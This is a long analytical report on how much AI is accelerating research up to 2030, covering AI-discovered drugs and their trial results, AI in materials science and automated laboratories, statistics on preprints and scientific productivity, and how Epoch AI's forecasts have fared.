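The table gives typical figures. The lengths and pass rates of the three phases are the FDA's, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The average cost of a single study and the time needed to get from a target to a drug candidate are from Santoro (2026).

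| Stage | Time | Cost of one study | Share that move on | Where AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | 4 to 6 years | No standard figure | No standard figure | Designing molecules, often in much less time |
| Phase 1: is it safe? | Several months | $4 million | 70% | Possibly fewer failures, thanks to better molecules |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | $13 million | 33% | No clear gain yet |
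| Phase 3: does it work in a large group? | 1 to 4 years | $20 million, often far more | 25 to 30% | Mostly statistics and paperwork |
| FDA review | 6 to 10 months | Small next to the trials | Most | Drafting the application |

Other estimates differ. Santoro puts the usual success rate at about 50 percent in Phase 1 and 40 percent in Phase 2, and most estimates for Phase 3 are above 50 percent. Cancer drugs take longer and fail more often than average. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $671 million for the three phases, including the cost of failures, and a less than 5 percent chance that a drug passes all three.

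The costs in the table add up to far less than the $2.6 billion often quoted as the price of a new drug. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) traces that figure to a 2014 Tufts University analysis. The Tufts estimate is higher because a phase usually takes several studies, and because it includes the cost of the many failures behind each success and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. About $1.1 billion of it is for work before human trials. This early spending covers the most failures and ties up money the longest, so Santoro's argument that designing the molecule was never the expensive part is true of a single project but less true per approved drug.

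AI can shorten this early work a lot. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports going from a target to a candidate in about 18 months for $2.6 million. Another company, Exscientia, needed less than a year of exploratory research for DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. The industry average is about 4.5 years. But its developers dropped DSP-1181 after Phase 1, so the time saved did not lead to a new treatment.

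### How much would faster discovery save?

This example uses invented round numbers that are roughly the right size for the industry. A drug takes 5 years before human trials, 6 years in trials and 1 year in review, for a total of 12 years. For every drug that wins approval, ten enter Phase 1, five reach Phase 2 and two reach Phase 3. Each drug costs $50 million before trials, and each phase adds a cost for every drug that reaches it: $25 million in Phase 1, $60 million in Phase 2 and $250 million in Phase 3. An approved drug therefore costs $1.55 billion, including the failures but not the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

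If AI halves the time and cost of the work before human trials and changes nothing afterwards, development takes 9.5 years instead of 12, a saving of 21 percent. The cost per approved drug falls by $250 million, or 16 percent. Even if AI did all the work before human trials instantly and at no cost, an approved drug would still take 7 years and cost $1.05 billion.

The next table compares this with higher success rates in trials. Both increases are by a factor of 1.7, so either one raises a new candidate's chance of approval from 10 to 17 percent.

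| Change | Years to approval | Cost per approved drug | Approved drugs per dollar, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | $1,550 million | 1 |
| Half the time and cost before trials | 9.5 | $1,300 million | 1.19 |
| Phase 1 success rises from 50 to 85 percent | 12 | $1,241 million | 1.25 |
| Phase 2 success rises from 40 to 68 percent | 12 | $1,118 million | 1.39 |
| Half the time and cost before trials, and 85 percent success in Phase 1 | 9.5 | $1,094 million | 1.42 |

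Success in Phase 2 matters more because a drug that fails there has cost $135 million, compared with $75 million for one that fails in Phase 1. A drug that fails in Phase 3 has cost $385 million. An AI that could predict whether a drug works would also prevent some Phase 3 failures, so the table probably understates its value.

The last row shows roughly the gain we would expect if AI companies' results so far held up across the whole industry and the AI itself cost little. A 1.4-fold gain would be large, but it would appear in approvals only after the new drugs finished their trials, mostly after 2030.

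### What AlphaFold changed

Biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to determine the shape of a single protein. AlphaFold's public database now has more than 200 million predicted shapes, roughly a thousand times as many as experiments had produced. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis describing this as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year".

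AlphaFold has saved time on the proteins whose shapes biologists needed, which is still a very large gain for structural biology. The estimate of total time saved assumes that a student would have spent five years on each shape. Nobody would have spent that long on most of these proteins, so the estimate is a poor measure of the time AlphaFold has saved.

According to bearablylight's *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, the FDA still approves about 50 drugs a year, and no AI-designed drug reached the market in the first five years after AlphaFold's launch. This is weak evidence against AlphaFold's usefulness, because a drug project begun with its help would normally still be in trials.

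Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, launched in 2021 to develop drugs using AlphaFold, is a more informative case. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Hassabis, who also runs the company, first expected human trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. IntuitionLabs found no sign that Isomorphic had tested a drug on people by the end of July. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a compound that fits it, but they can't tell from the shape whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

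### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

The best-known success rates for AI-discovered molecules come from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 of these molecules had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 had succeeded. That is 88 percent, compared with 40 to 65 percent for the industry. In Phase 2, their success rate was only about 40 percent.

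One explanation is that Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out. AI is good at designing molecules because chemists know the rules and have a lot of data. Biologists understand the causes of most diseases much less well, so AI has less to learn from.

The high Phase 1 success rate may also partly reflect a selection effect. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI projects work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* states that many of the results come from the companies themselves, and that some companies call a drug "AI-discovered" when AI helped with only one step.

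The Phase 2 figure is even less certain because it comes from only ten trials. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 17 to 69 percent. The comparison also depends on which industry average is used. Santoro uses about 40 percent, which would mean no improvement, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports an average of 29 percent from the data firm PitchBook.

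The evidence has grown slowly since then. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 conference abstract reporting that 63 companies had 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, but only eight had completed Phase 2. Eight is fewer than in the older BCG analysis, presumably because the two define an AI drug differently. If the usual success rate is 40 percent and AI raises it to 60, researchers would need about 50 completed Phase 2 trials to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

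Better design tools produce more drug candidates, all of which need trials. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares Phase 2 to a slow toll booth, where a Ferrari waits as long as an old Toyota. Suppose one in five drugs tested in Phase 2 is eventually approved. If AI doubles the number of good candidates but companies can still afford only five Phase 2 trials, they still get one approved drug. They gain only if they can tell which five candidates to test.

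### The AI drugs closest to approval

No AI-discovered drug had FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked, on 18 November 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda. In a Phase 3 trial, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent on a rival drug, deucravacitinib (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The FDA should decide whether to approve it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

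People could dispute whether zasocitinib is an AI drug, because Nimbus discovered it using both machine learning and physics-based simulation. Deucravacitinib, on sale since 2022, acts on the same protein, so developers already knew that the target worked. The trial therefore shows how much a better molecule can help patients, but not whether AI can find new targets.

Rentosertib, an experimental drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test of that. Insilico says its AI both chose the drug's target and designed the molecule. The first part of Phase 2 testing had 71 patients in four groups of about 18. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out had risen by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fallen by 20 millilitres on a placebo. This is promising, but the groups were small and the trial was short.

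Phase 3 will give a clearer answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug. IntuitionLabs reports a planned enrolment of about 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks. If enrolment takes a year, the last patient will finish in autumn 2028, which leaves about two years for analysis and review before the end of 2030. Approval by then is possible if everything goes well.

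Insilico calls this the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug made with generative AI. However, in December 2025 Generate:Biomedicines started a Phase 3 trial of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that it engineered with AI. The company plans to enrol about 1,600 patients across two trials.

Primack and Rychlewski (2026) report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* that investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. They cite a paper in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery that calls the clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". That seems fair as of 2026, but most of these companies' drugs are too new for anyone to know whether the money was well spent.

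### New materials, on paper and in the oven

Materials scientists don't need clinical trials, so AI might help them sooner. Google DeepMind trained its materials tool, GNoME, on known crystals to predict the energy of new ones. A crystal is stable if its atoms can't reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds. In 2023, the company published 2.2 million predicted crystals and classed about 380,000 of them as stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which suggests that many of the predictions are sound.

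The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predicted materials in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. The number of predicted materials is therefore a poor measure of progress in the field.

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was an attempt to speed up the next step, making the materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them in a furnace and measure the product with X-rays. Software then identifies the product and, if it is the wrong compound, chooses another recipe. The A-Lab's developers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new.

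In 2024, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found that the software had often misread the X-ray patterns. The predictions also assumed that each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials of this kind. The A-Lab's developers replied that their aim was to show what a laboratory could do by itself, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better.

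The dispute shows that when a laboratory works faster, checking its products can become the bottleneck. If an expert needs a day to verify each product, checking 41 takes about eight working weeks, more than three times as long as the robots took to make them.

### What can automated laboratories do in 2026?

Automated laboratories work best when each experiment is small, quick and easy for a machine to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs robotic laboratories, reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested the mixtures, which a person could hardly have done by hand, and the best one cut the cost of the protein by about 40 percent, from $698 to $422 a gram. But the result covers only one protein, and the reactions take hours, while many experiments in biology take months.

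Animal experiments are harder to speed up. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data within 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The company saved most of the time by building its own animal facility, getting its experimental protocols approved in advance, and keeping veterinarians on standby. A one-day test can show whether a compound has an early effect in a mouse, but not whether it slows a disease that takes months to develop.

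Scientists can also change the experiment that AI proposes. Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A reader of Blekhman's essay noticed that the scientists had used cells and test material that were easier to get than those Robin suggested. If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, it will matter more which ideas people choose to test and how closely the tests match the proposals.

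### Can anyone remove the delays?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the drugs approved by 2030 will be ones already in development, and that under current rules AI is unlikely to contribute to any approved drug by then. The first claim is very likely right for nearly all drugs, because trials take so long. The second could prove wrong as early as March 2027 if the FDA approves zasocitinib and one counts it as an AI drug. Epoch AI also expects faster digital research to give companies and governments stronger reasons to remove the physical bottlenecks.

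Blekhman thinks institutions are the main constraint in biomedical research. Scientists wait 12 to 18 months for a grant, and many more months for ethics approval, data agreements and peer review. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up only 5 percent of a project, by Amdahl's law AI can save little time by speeding them up. He argues that a funder who decided within four weeks would save far more.

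This argument is stronger for speed than for efficiency. A scientist who waits a year for a grant usually works on something else in the meantime, so a faster decision brings the results sooner but doesn't necessarily produce more per dollar. Efficiency does suffer, though, when researchers spend time rewriting failed applications or expensive facilities stand idle while people wait for approval.

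Optimists expect much more from AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicts that it could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Robert Nelsen of the investment firm Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that he also expects AI to transform the industry, but that this will require more biological data and regulatory reform.

Better predictions could make trials smaller. Suppose only half of the patients with a disease can respond to a drug. The average effect across all patients is then half the effect among those who can respond, so detecting it takes about four times as many patients. If AI could identify the responders in advance, a company could screen 600 patients and enroll the 300 who can respond, instead of running a trial of 1,200. Regulators might still want safety data from more people, and the method works only if biologists know what distinguishes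 the responders, which is often hard to discover.

Companies could also run trials faster. The main comparison in the zasocitinib trial took 16 weeks, while Phase 3 usually takes one to four years. Much of the remaining time is spent setting up sites, finding patients and watching for late side effects. Companies took COVID-19 vaccines from a genetic sequence to emergency authorisation in less than a year by overlapping the phases, with governments sharing the financial risk. But infections were so common that the trials quickly showed whether the vaccines worked. For a slow disease like pulmonary fibrosis, patients may need a year of treatment before a trial can show whether a drug works.

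AI may not help much with organising trials. Bijan Salehizadeh, another investor whom Primack and Rychlewski interviewed, expects it to handle statistics and medical writing but not to negotiate with hundreds of hospitals or enrol patients. Faster FDA reviews would save little time by themselves, since a priority review already takes about 6 months instead of the standard 10. Regulators could save much more time by accepting smaller trials or earlier signs that a drug works, but they would then approve more ineffective or unsafe drugs.

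If reforms cut trials and review from 7 years to 4, and AI halved the 5 years before them, development would take 6.5 years instead of 12. A project started in January 2027 would still not produce an approved drug until mid-2033. Only drugs already in trials, or close to them, can reach patients by 2030, and for most of those it is too late for better AI to improve the choice of target or the design of the molecule.

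## Do publication, patent and productivity statistics show a gain yet?

If AI were already making research more efficient overall, the gain might show up in statistics that cover many fields. The number of papers responds first, and it has risen sharply. Patents and productivity respond years later, and even by 2030 a gain of realistic size would barely show in the productivity figures.

### The flood of preprints

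The largest preprint website, arXiv, mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions grew by about 10 percent a year for eight years, then by 40 percent a year for two. If the earlier growth rate had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026.

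If research input grew by 3 percent a year, roughly as American R&D spending did in 2024, then papers per unit of input rose by about 85 percent in two years. That would be a very large gain in efficiency if every paper represented the same amount of progress.

The people who run arXiv don't think science has improved that much. Gault (2026) reports that they see more "thin papers of narrow scope", more cases of one study split into several papers, and many more AI-written papers that are dense. Volunteers screen the submissions, and a fairly small group of authors takes up much of their time with weak papers. This can delay other people's work by days or weeks. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for support.

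On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, which restricts only the most prolific submitters and doesn't limit total submissions.

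Avasthi (2026) objects that some of the extra papers reflect faster research. Someone with AI tools and automated equipment can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and the cap ties the pace of publication to the time volunteers have. Some authors may well be working faster, but we can't tell them apart from people who split one study into four just by counting submissions.

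In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined the full text of about 70,000 papers and two decades of arXiv's records. Submissions in arXiv's AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other large categories had sped up only a little. Papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before. Much of the new work was about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so it is clearer that AI has given researchers a new subject than that it has made them faster.

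Established authors put their names on more papers, but mainly because author lists got longer. If four people each write one paper and list all four as authors, each is credited with four papers, although the group has still produced only four. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, established authors' output was roughly flat.

Brand also had GPT-5.4 look for mistakes in 4,800 proofs. If mathematicians were routinely checking their drafts with AI, GPT-5.4 should have found fewer mistakes in more recent proofs. Instead, the number seems to have risen in 2025, and some of the mistakes were simple algebra slips. Many authors evidently weren't using AI for checks it could do well, so the lack of a gain may be due more to slow adoption than to AI's limitations. Most of Brand's evidence ends in 2025, before the best current agents existed, and it leaves out research that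 companies don't publish.

### Do scientists who use AI produce more?

Another approach is to compare scientists who use AI with those who don't. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, Science, 2025) did this with 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, measured how its word choices differed from the original authors', and used the differences to flag later abstracts as written with AI's help. They counted scientists as AI users from their first flagged paper onwards, and compared their output before and after that date with that of similar scientists who had no flagged papers.

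Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose among AI users by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent on SSRN (social sciences). They left out core AI fields, so the boom in AI research doesn't explain the rise.

Part of the rise in output might come from how the study dates the start of AI use. Suppose a scientist writes one paper in a quiet year and three in a busy one. The busy year gives three chances for an abstract to be flagged, so the study is more likely to date the start of AI use to that year, which makes the rise in output look like an effect of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

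There is some evidence of a real effect, though. The gains were largest among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43 to 89 percent, and smaller among probable native English speakers, at 24 to 46 percent. AI would produce this difference if it makes writing in a second language easier, whereas a busy year should raise output about equally in both groups.

But faster writing is unlikely to explain the whole rise. By Amdahl's law, even if AI had eliminated writing time, writing would have had to take up 27 percent of a scientist's working time for output to rise by 36 percent, and 37 percent for output to rise by 60 percent. The AI tools of 2023 and 2024 saved much less time than that. They may have helped with other tasks too, but some of the measured gain probably comes from less substantial papers or from differences between users and non-users.

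The study also found that, among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference, while among papers with signs of AI they were less likely to. Editors and reviewers could once treat polished, sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful work, but now they have to examine the work itself. This extra work for reviewers offsets some of the time that authors save.

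Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used far more data, but mostly on older kinds of AI. They examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, and trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which ones used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

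These ratios are far too large to be the effect of AI alone. Scientists with plenty of money, data and computing are more likely to take up AI, and would publish more even without it. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, and they conclude that AI itself contributes. AI may contribute, but scientists with similar early records can still differ in ambition, funding or choice of topic.

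AI papers also had about 1.3 (19 percent) fewer authors on average, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists. This may reflect different work rather than a gain in efficiency, since a team that applies machine learning to existing data needs fewer people than one that collects samples from a glacier.

### Does AI narrow science?

Hao and colleagues' best-known finding is that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how widely a random batch of papers spread out. AI papers spread out 4.63 percent less than other papers. Scientists doing follow-up work on AI papers also engaged with one another 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues think the main reason is that AI draws people towards questions with plenty of data.

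Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* takes this as a sign that what helps a scientist's career may not help the field, but notes that the links are only associations. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) replies that the narrowing need not be bad, because if a new tool works well on some questions, it makes sense to work on those first. Another reply, also on Programmable Mutter, is that AI could give scientists time for harder ideas and make it easier to work outside their discipline.

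The comparison is also between AI papers and other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole, although they might if most scientists came to work the same way.

Other studies point in the opposite direction. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) analysed over a million papers and rated them as creative if they were both novel and often cited. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth, a big difference when only 10% of papers can be in that group. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in new ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new concepts. But AI was fashionable, which attracts citations whatever the quality of the work. One of the measures was also citations over ten years,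 and no paper written with ChatGPT is that old yet.

Kusumegi and colleagues found signs that language models broaden what scientists read. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing shifted toward newer and less-cited papers, compared with people who came through Google, and opened books 26 percent more often. Scientists who wrote with AI also cited newer work. The evidence on breadth is mixed, and none of it covers the AI agents of 2026.

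### Could AI slow science down?

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI might increase the number of papers while reducing progress. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress stayed constant or slowed by the available measures. Their evidence includes the fall in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured, and a survey in which scientists rated Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1980s as no more important than those from the 1910s.

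One possible cause is limited attention. In a hypothetical field where 1,000 scientists each read 100 papers a year, 10,000 new papers a year would get an average of 10 readers each. If AI doubled the number of papers, the average would fall to 5. Scientists short of time tend to choose papers by well-known authors on familiar topics, so a paper with an unusual idea may get no readers. Authors who expect this have a reason to stick to safe topics. Progress could then slow even if the extra papers were as good as the old ones.

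Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about mistakes, because using AI takes much less skill than noticing when it has gone wrong. They report that errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields before chatbots became common. AI could also lead scientists to keep a wrong theory by making its predictions more accurate. Ancient astronomers wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the universe, but they still predicted the planets' movements accurately because they kept adding small circles to the orbits.

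One reader objected that the essay deals with the language models of 2025, while the AI leaders it criticises were talking about much more capable future systems. That is a fair objection to using the essay as a forecast for 2030. AI could also ease the shortage of attention by reading papers and pointing people to the good ones, and the Bing results suggest that even an early chatbot led people away from the usual famous papers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that use AI to find errors in published work, but they think such tools will help science only if journals and funders reward people for checking.

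Their argument also applies mainly to academic science, where careers depend on publishing. Development accounts for two thirds of American R&D spending, and companies do most of it. They lose money if a product doesn't work, no matter how many papers they publish. So AI could slow some academic fields and still make R&D as a whole more efficient.

### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, the most striking evidence that AI helps whole laboratories was *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024), by a doctoral student in economics at MIT. It described a large American company that had given its materials scientists an AI tool for designing new substances. The paper said the company had introduced the tool to its teams in random order, which would have made the study close to a randomised trial. It claimed that, among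 more than 1,000 researchers, those with AI discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations (summarised in The Decoder, *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data*).

The paper attracted wide press coverage, praise from leading economists and an invitation to revise it for a top journal. Then people raised concerns with MIT, which held a confidential review in February 2025. In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT said it went public because the paper was already influencing discussions of AI and science. The author is no longer at the university. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a March 2025 report by the US Congress's research service among its documents on the case, so the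 paper's claims seem to have reached people who advise lawmakers.

Without the materials study, there is no good measurement of how much AI raises the output of an industrial laboratory. The company in the study was anonymous, and nobody else could inspect the data. The numbers were easy to believe partly because they looked reasonable. A 44 percent gain in discovery shrank to 17 percent by the time it reached products, as a bottleneck model would predict. The study also seemed to fill a gap, since hardly anyone had followed a gain from AI from the laboratory to a product.

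### What patents and research spending can show

Patents are closer to useful inventions than papers are, but they appear late. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it, so applications filed in the second half of 2029 will become public only in 2031. American patents per unit of R&D had been rising for decades before generative AI, according to Fort and colleagues, so a further rise might only continue that trend. AI also makes patents easier to write, as it does papers, so companies may file for ideas they used to consider too minor.

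Research spending is even harder to interpret because it measures input. NCSES's latest estimate is that spending rose a little over 3 percent after inflation in 2024, which could be consistent with AI making research more productive or having no effect. If AI does make research more productive, a company might spend less to get the same results, or it might spend more because each project earns a higher return. The companies that develop AI are also raising their research budgets quickly, which adds to the national total whether or not AI helps anyone else.

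### From discovery to productivity

Blekhman compares AI in science with the productivity paradox of computers. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising around computers. Agrawal and colleagues expect AI in science to need similar investments in training and new ways of working.

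Discoveries also take time to affect the economy. In a 1991 survey of American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found an average of about seven years between an academic finding and the first product or process based on it. The first sale has little effect on national productivity, which rises only as many firms adopt the invention. James Adams estimated in 1990 that the full delay between academic science and industrial productivity is roughly 20 years. A company's own development work can raise productivity much sooner, especially in software, but most of the academic research that AI improved in 2026 would not affect productivity until after 2030.

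### How much would a 20 percent gain add by 2030?

Agrawal and colleagues use a standard formula in which the stock of knowledge grows at a rate equal to scientists' productivity multiplied by their number. They treat productivity as the product of four terms, one each for finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. A gain of only about 5 percent at each stage would therefore raise research efficiency by 20 percent, and knowledge would grow 20 percent faster than without AI.

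The effect on the economy would be much smaller. By Epoch AI's figures, R&D accounts for about half of the 0.8 percent annual growth in American total factor productivity, so a 20 percent gain in research efficiency would add 0.08 percentage points a year. The table shows how much the gain would raise productivity by the end of 2030. The last column is based on the generous assumption that R&D causes all growth in total factor productivity.

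| How the 20 percent gain arrives | R&D causes half of growth | R&D causes all growth |
|---|---|---|
| All at once at the start of 2026, with no delay | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Gradually over five years, with no delay | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gradually, with a two-year delay | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Gradually, with a seven-year delay | 0 | 0 |

Even 0.2 percent would be worth about $60 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion, but it would be too small to see in the statistics. Productivity growth varies a lot from year to year. For example, it rose sharply in 2021 and turned negative in 2022. If annual growth varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, economists would need more than 600 years of data to distinguish an extra 0.08 points a year from chance by the usual statistical standard.

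A visible jump in productivity before 2030 would also be hard to interpret, because national figures combine gains from more efficient research with gains from AI helping people do ordinary work faster. Agrawal and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55 percent over ten years. Acemoglu left out changes in how science works because he considered large ones unlikely within a decade. On his cautious estimate, faster ordinary work could add as much as 0.27 percent over five years, more than the 0.2 percent that a gradual gain in research efficiency would add even if it raised productivity without delay.

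## What do forecasters expect by 2030, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Hardly any forecasters predict how AI will affect research efficiency. Most predict what AI will be able to do or how fast AI companies will improve it, so the effect on research has to be inferred. Since 2025, most have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but in the few cases where anyone has checked, they overestimated how soon it would help people get work done.

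### From computing power to research tasks

The most detailed forecast for research is *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned and Epoch AI published in September 2025. It starts from the computing power used to train the largest models, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI found no convincing reason for this growth to stop before 2030. If it continues, training the largest models in 2030 would take about 1,000 times as much computing power as in 2025.

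Once models begin to make progress on a benchmark, their scores usually keep rising as computing grows. Epoch AI therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores on each benchmark over time and extended it into the future. It then considered what a model that solved the benchmark could do for a researcher, and concluded that by 2030 AI will write complex scientific software from a plain-language description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into computer-checked proofs, and answer difficult questions about laboratory procedures.

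This method can't predict anything about a task on which AI has made no progress, because there is no trend to extend. Epoch AI gave the example of proving a substantial new theorem without help. Epoch AI therefore presents its forecast as a minimum.

### Where the 10 to 20 percent comes from

Epoch AI also predicts that AI assistants will probably raise productivity by at least 10 to 20 percent in research that doesn't involve experiments. It attributes the figure to the Copilot trials by Cui and colleagues, who estimated a 26 percent increase with a margin of error that included 10 to 20 percent.

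A shorter summary, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, derives the 10 percent figure differently. Six of seven studies of programmers found gains of 20 to 70 percent, and the seventh, METR's first trial, found a slowdown of about 20 percent. Epoch AI started from a gain of 20 percent and presumably lowered it to 10 percent to allow for scientists' work being harder to automate. The summary says that AI would "eventually" bring this gain, while the full report treats it as a minimum for 2030.

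The figure is therefore a cautious guess based on programming, and it applies only to certain tasks. If half the work in a project happens at a desk, a 10 to 20 percent gain in that half speeds up the whole project by only 5 to 9 percent. That is much less than the roughly 30 percent needed to offset five years of falling research productivity across the economy.

### How Epoch AI's predictions have turned out

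Several of the predictions were specific enough to check after little more than a year.

| Prediction in September 2025 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI solves SWE-bench, the bug-fixing test, in 2026 | Correct |
| AI solves RE-Bench, the machine-learning engineering test, in 2027 | Probably happened early, in February 2026 |
| AI solves FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions, in 2027 at the earliest | AI has solved every question in the hardest tier at least once |
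| AI may plausibly prove substantial results by itself before 2030 | Happened within about a year |
| Algorithms have no particular reason to improve faster than before | Probably wrong, at least for Anthropic |
| Digital research advances more than physical research | Correct so far |
| Few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from the AI of 2025 | Too early to tell |

The RE-Bench result is uncertain because Epoch AI's threshold for solving the test was an average score, while the 97 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 is a pass rate. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that in September GPT-6 Astra solved the last question in FrontierMath's hardest tier that no earlier model had solved. Having every question solved by at least one model is a lower standard than having one model answer them all in a single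 attempt.

The largest error concerned proofs. For most of OpenAI's October 2026 results, people did little beyond choosing the problems. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that no systematic test of proving substantial theorems existed, but it now has one. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

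Epoch AI also underestimated the pace of change. It cited 3.3-fold annual growth in METR's time horizon, but the most recent rate reported, a doubling every 3.6 months, is tenfold a year. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled without faster growth in computing, better algorithms must account for much of the difference. Epoch AI had named whether computing is the main limit as a key uncertainty, and warned that AI could improve faster than it predicted if it is not.

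### Asking experts and superforecasters

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study on whether AI could greatly speed up AI progress. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI forecasting or technical AI research, and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions on other subjects.

The study measured progress by "effective compute", which combines more computing with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

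The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. METR then asked both groups to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. Supposing that AI beat people on RE-Bench, where tasks take about a day, made little difference because many forecasters already expected that by 2027.

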